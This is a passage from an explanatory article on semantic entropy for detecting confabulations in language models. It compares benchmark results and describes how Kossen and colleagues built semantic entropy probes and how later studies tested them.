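| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.625 | 0.661 | 0.716 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.660 | 0.697 | 0.685 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.590 | 0.647 | 0.769 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.587 | 0.625 | 0.739 | 0.740 |

Self-evaluation resembles P(True) but does not show the model other sampled answers. SAPLMA is a small neural network that reads the hidden states for the question and answer. Li and colleagues trained it on labelled examples, using 60% of each dataset. Semantic entropy ranked last of the four methods on every model.

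The implementation differed from OATML's, which may explain part of the drop. It used five samples instead of ten and a smaller model, RoBERTa, to judge entailment. It also weighted each sample by its whole-sequence probability, apparently without length normalisation. This weighting can hide disagreement between answers. If two answers with different meanings have log-probabilities of −20 and −25, the more likely one gets over 99% of the weight and the entropy is only 0.04, whereas counting the answers equally would give 0.69.

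Outside question answering, the scores were often close to chance. They ranged from 0.51 to 0.62 on maths problems and from 0.52 to 0.56 on summaries. The maths prompts asked for step-by-step solutions, so an entailment model had to compare whole chains of reasoning and may have put two solutions with the same final number in different clusters. In OATML's maths test, by contrast, the models had to reply in one sentence.

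Goloburda and colleagues used a separate implementation and found that grouping answers by meaning helped very little. On questions with one right answer, semantic entropy scored 0.589 and entropy over exact word sequences scored 0.587, which fell to 0.561 with length normalisation. These results exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Semantic entropy scored above 0.7 in other tests, including those in *The Illusion of Progress*. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports a score of 0.716 for semantic entropy with Qwen3 8B on one of its two question collections, where the paper's own method scored 0.761. That method uses the model's raw token scores, which can still vary when the sampled answers all agree.

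Differences in answer length may explain some of this variation. On SQuAD, Nguyen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and the number of meaning clusters.

Later results mostly support OATML's remark about P(True) and capable models. Self-evaluation beat semantic entropy on all four models in the table, by the widest margins on the two Qwen3 models. When Goloburda and colleagues asked models to state their confidence on questions with one right answer, GPT-4.1 scored 0.855 on their scale and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.427. For such questions, asking a capable model for its confidence may now work better than sampling ten answers and take less compute, though it did badly on questions with several right answers.

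### How many errors are confabulations

OATML concluded that confabulations are "a principal category of errors". The tests did not measure this directly, because they counted every wrong answer as an error, whatever its cause. OATML inferred it because semantic entropy, which is suited only to detecting confabulations, did better than embedding regression, which can in principle learn to detect any kind of error.

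This inference is weak, because embedding regression may be a poor detector, and a poor detector would lose to semantic entropy even if confabulations were a minority of errors. Embedding regression had to learn a pattern across thousands of numbers from 400 labelled examples. SAPLMA's scores suggest that hidden states contain much more information about errors than embedding regression extracted, although SAPLMA is a more flexible classifier and the models were different.

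The 2023 cluster counts are better evidence. When the largest OPT model was wrong on TriviaQA, its ten samples averaged nearly four meanings, so many of its errors must have been unstable. On CoQA, where the model could read the passage, the average was below two. The choice of test therefore matters, and OATML withheld the passages in 2024 partly to induce confabulations. It also left out the unanswerable questions in the newer version of SQuAD, which the dataset's designers had written to cause mistakes, because it did not consider these mistakes confabulations. The results support the conclusion for models answering from memory, but they are a poor guide to systems that look up documents first.

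The article also describes its scores as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, since consistent errors lower those scores. That is reasonable, but scoring all errors is more informative than testing on confabulations alone. A test on confabulations alone would be nearly circular, because variation between samples is part of what defines a confabulation and is also what semantic entropy measures.

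Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, an attempt to count types of error, although Gal also co-wrote the Nature article. They reserve the term for a confident error that persists however one rephrases the question, changes the instructions or adjusts the sampling. If any of these changes produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". A wrong answer about Sotorasib would therefore be a semantic illusion, because the model sometimes gives the right one. A model that invents a different function for STARD10 each time, and never the right one, would be confabulating under both definitions.

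Kim and colleagues applied their test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Of the wrong responses, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations in the new sense, and in the remaining 2% the model expressed uncertainty. Many errors were therefore unstable, but the 62% were not all confabulations in OATML's sense, because rewording the question caused some of the changes in the answers.

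When the instructions told the models they could say "I don't know", the share of persistent confident errors fell from 36% to 4%, and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%. Seven uncertainty-based detectors, which did not include semantic entropy, missed on average half of the remaining persistent errors.

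## Jannik Kossen's part and the probes that followed

Jannik Kossen is the second of four authors on the *Nature* article, but was not an author of the 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues. *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of AI*, the University of Oxford computer science department's version of the press release, says that Farquhar, Kossen and Kuhn "share lead authorship" of the article. The shared credit does not show who devised which part of the revised method.

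Kossen was a doctoral student at Oxford from 2020 to 2024. Kossen's OATML profile lists Gal and the statistician Tom Rainforth as supervisors. The thesis, *Advancing data-efficient deep learning*, is about learning from scarce data. It includes ways of testing a model with fewer labelled examples, a subject on which Kossen had already published with Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth.

OATML credits the *Nature* article's four authors with its released code. The code reproduces the experiments on short phrases and full sentences, and builds on the now-deprecated code for the 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues.

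In the University of Oxford press release, Kossen described the method as estimating "semantic probabilities" and said its appeal was that "it uses the LLMs themselves to do this conversion" from probabilities of word sequences to probabilities of meanings.

### Predicting the entropy from a single answer

Semantic entropy typically requires 5 to 10 extra answers to every question, plus the entailment checks. In the press release, Gal called this "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. But *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Gal co-authored and which came out the same month, described the extra computation as a major hurdle to practical use. It proposed predicting the entropy from the model's hidden state, which takes only one answer.

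Kossen's role in this paper is much better documented. He conceived the idea and wrote the paper. He and Muhammed Razzak mentored Jiatong Han, who wrote the code and ran all the experiments. Kossen, Razzak, Lisa Schut and Shreshth Malik had first tried the idea in a hackathon.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's hidden state. To train a semantic entropy probe, Kossen and colleagues first had the language model answer each question once, always choosing the most likely next token, and stored the hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and computed discrete semantic entropy from the share of answers in each cluster.

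Next, they divided the questions into a high-entropy group and a low-entropy group. With $H_j$ for the entropy of question $j$, the cut-off $\gamma$ is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{low}})^2+\sum_{H_j\geq\gamma}(H_j-\bar H_{\text{high}})^2,$$

where $\bar H_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar H_{\text{high}}$ are the averages of the two groups. Suppose four questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.50 and 2.30. Putting only the last one in the high group gives a total of 0.13, whereas splitting them two and two gives 1.67, so the first split wins. In practice the choice mattered little, since an even split worked nearly as well.

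The probe itself is a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the hidden state $h$:

$$p(\text{high entropy}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Training fits only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Each hidden state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, and for their main comparisons Kossen and colleagues joined the states from five neighbouring layers. They used 2,000 training examples for short answers and 1,000 for sentence-length ones.

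Training a semantic entropy probe does not require anyone to mark answers as right or wrong, so any suitable set of questions would work. An accuracy probe has the same form but needs those marks, because it learns to predict correctness directly. The embedding regression in the *Nature* tests was a classifier of this kind.

The probes still require many sampled answers, but only for training. With 2,000 questions and eleven answers to each, the model has to produce 22,000 answers once. After that, scoring a new answer takes little more than a weighted sum. The user must have access to the model's hidden states, so the probes don't work on models that return only text, although discrete semantic entropy does.

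Kossen and colleagues still gave the 2023 average over clusters as the standard estimator of semantic entropy. The flaw in that estimator did not affect the probes, because the team trained them on the discrete variant.

### Scoring a question before the model answers it

The probe can read the hidden state at the last token of the answer or, before the model has generated anything, at the last token of the question. The second option needs only one pass through the model, and a system could use it to decline a question or look something up without first generating an answer.

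This worked almost as well as reading the state after the answer. On short answers, with the probe reading the end of the answer, the AUROC for telling high entropy from low was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and it generally rose towards the later layers. With sentence-length answers, it more often peaked in the middle layers. Kossen and colleagues suggested that the last layers mostly carry information about the next token, which in a full sentence often depends more on grammar than on the answer's content.

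Some of the highest scores are misleading. For Llama 2 7B on BioASQ, the life-sciences dataset, the AUROC was very high even in early layers. BioASQ was the only one of the four datasets with many yes-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the type of question, without detecting what the model knows.

To check for such shortcuts, Kossen and colleagues added a passage to TriviaQA questions in which the model could easily find the answer. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84, about the level of six equally likely meanings, to 0.50. Although the probe's training data had no prompts with passages, its predicted probability of high entropy also dropped from the values around 0.9 that were typical without the passage.

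The questions stayed the same, so the probe cannot have been responding only to their topic or form. It might still have been responding to the presence of a passage, which a control using an irrelevant passage of the same length could have tested. The starting accuracy is also odd, because the paper elsewhere reports 64.8% for the same model on TriviaQA with short answers and does not explain the difference.

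### Familiar and unseen datasets

Predicting entropy is useful only if it helps to find wrong answers, so the most important comparison is with accuracy probes. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two kinds of probe did about equally well, which is a good result for the entropy probes because they were trained without correctness labels. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of accuracy probes to 0.028 in favour of entropy probes.

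The entropy probes did better on unseen datasets. Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other three. Entropy probes led in all six combinations:

| Model | Lead over accuracy probes, AUROC points |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 9.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.7 |
| Llama 2 70B, two answer lengths | 7.9 and 2.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.2 |

Full semantic entropy, naive entropy and P(True) all did better than either probe, but each needed ten extra answers per question.

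Kossen and colleagues offered two explanations for why semantic entropy probes generalized better than accuracy probes. Uncertainty is a property of the model itself, so its hidden states should reflect uncertainty more directly than they reflect correctness, which depends on facts outside the model and on labels that may be wrong. An accuracy probe may also learn features specific to its training data, such as a subject the model happens to do well on, that don't help on other data.

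In support of the first explanation, they found that probes predicted high entropy more accurately than correctness. But the yes-no questions in BioASQ show that entropy probes can exploit peculiarities of a dataset too, so a high score for predicting entropy on familiar questions is weak evidence about why the probes transfer.

### Independent tests of the probes

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested both kinds of probe on four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probes read the hidden state before the answer, and the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The table gives the average AUROC across the four models. Its last column is for a classifier that combines the two probes, averaged here from the scores for each model:

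| Dataset | Entropy probe | Accuracy probe | Full semantic entropy | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.826 | 0.824 |
| BioASQ | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.732 |
| MedicalQA | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.702 | 0.662 |

Accuracy probes clearly beat entropy probes on two of the datasets and matched them on the third, a somewhat worse result for entropy probes than the near parity of 2024. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so small differences mean little. The combined result on TriviaQA is the most interesting because it nearly matches full semantic entropy without extra sampling, but it requires correctness labels, which the entropy probe was meant to avoid.

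The two signals complement each other because some wrong answers have no semantic entropy. With Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of 0, but the accuracy probe still gave them different scores, often rating the wrong ones as riskier. On that model, the accuracy probe scored 0.888, higher than even full semantic entropy at 0.844.

An entropy probe cannot be expected to find such errors, since its training labels mark a consistent false answer as low risk. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an extreme case on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Full semantic entropy, computed from five samples, had an AUROC of only 0.58, while probes for correctness scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

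None of this tests the main claim for entropy probes, that they work better on unseen data. Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Shed-Hd* and got the opposite result. They trained both kinds of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, using BioASQ, TriviaQA and a collection of Jeopardy questions. They measured performance by macro-F1, which averages how well a method identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. Averaged over the three datasets, accuracy probes scored 0.693 on familiar questions and 0.614 on unseen ones, while entropy probes scored 0.635 and 0.576. The entropy probes' score dropped less on unseen questions but was lower on both kinds.

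This is weak evidence against Kossen and colleagues. It comes from a single small model that got at most 42% of the test questions right, and the paper's reference list gives the wrong author names for the work it was checking. Macro-F1 also puts entropy probes at a disadvantage because it depends on a cut-off. An entropy probe learns to separate high entropy from low, and that dividing line may not match the one between right and wrong answers. A probe can therefore rank answers well, and so have a high AUROC, but still have a low macro-F1.

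The result is unlikely to be explained by Vathul and colleagues reading only the last layer. In most of the 2024 comparisons, the layers Kossen and colleagues selected for entropy probes included the last one, while the best layers for accuracy probes were often in the middle.

Other studies confirm that accuracy probes transfer badly, but they don't test whether entropy probes transfer any better. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), the AUROC of correctness probes fell from 0.87 on familiar data to 0.62 on unfamiliar data. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports a similar result for linear probes on Qwen3 8B. Raising the number of training biographies from 64 to 256 improved the AUROC on biographies from 0.648 to 0.782, but the average on eight other datasets rose only from 0.581 to 0.620. Full semantic entropy did worse than the probe trained on 256 biographies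 when both were tested on biographies, but it did better on average on the other eight datasets, at 0.668.

Training probes directly on errors can work very well when labels are plentiful. In a 2025 paper, Oscar Obeso and colleagues used web searches to label invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Probes trained on these detailed labels scored 0.90 on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy computed with the full sampling method.

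Entropy probes have also become components of other detectors, such as *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025), which is designed for systems that retrieve documents before answering. It compares the predicted entropy before and after the parts of the network thought to store facts, to gauge how much the model is relying on memory. Wang reported accuracy gains of 3% to 10% over an earlier detector that compared word probabilities instead.

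### Kossen's later papers

Kossen's later work with the Oxford group departed from entropy as a training target. In 2025, Han, Kossen, Gal and others published *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*. Phillips and colleagues class it among the methods that learn correctness from labels, which the 2024 paper had argued against for unfamiliar data.

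In a 2024 paper, Benedict Tjandra, Razzak, Kossen and colleagues used semantic entropy to fine-tune models to abstain from questions on which their answers were uncertain, rather than attaching a detector. They also proposed a measure that accounts for both accuracy and willingness to answer, since a model could avoid every error by refusing every question. Phillips and colleagues pointed out that this measure describes a single balance between the two, whereas an adjustable threshold lets the user choose the balance.

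Kossen and Gal also co-wrote a 2025 study of women's health with Jahan Penny-Dimri and others, published in a *Lancet* journal. They tested semantic entropy on material from the UK membership examinations for obstetricians and gynaecologists. According to the abstract on OATML's site, semantic entropy identified uncertain responses better than perplexity, a standard measure based on token probabilities.

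Freddie Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues presented a more theoretical paper, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, at ICML in 2025. They argue that researchers use these two terms for more than two distinct quantities, and that popular entropy-based measures can be poor estimates of what people take them to measure. This is relevant to Aichberger and colleagues' derivation, which had classed semantic entropy as aleatoric. Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed defining uncertainty in terms of the decisions a prediction has to support, and found that the popular measures can still help in choosing which data to collect.
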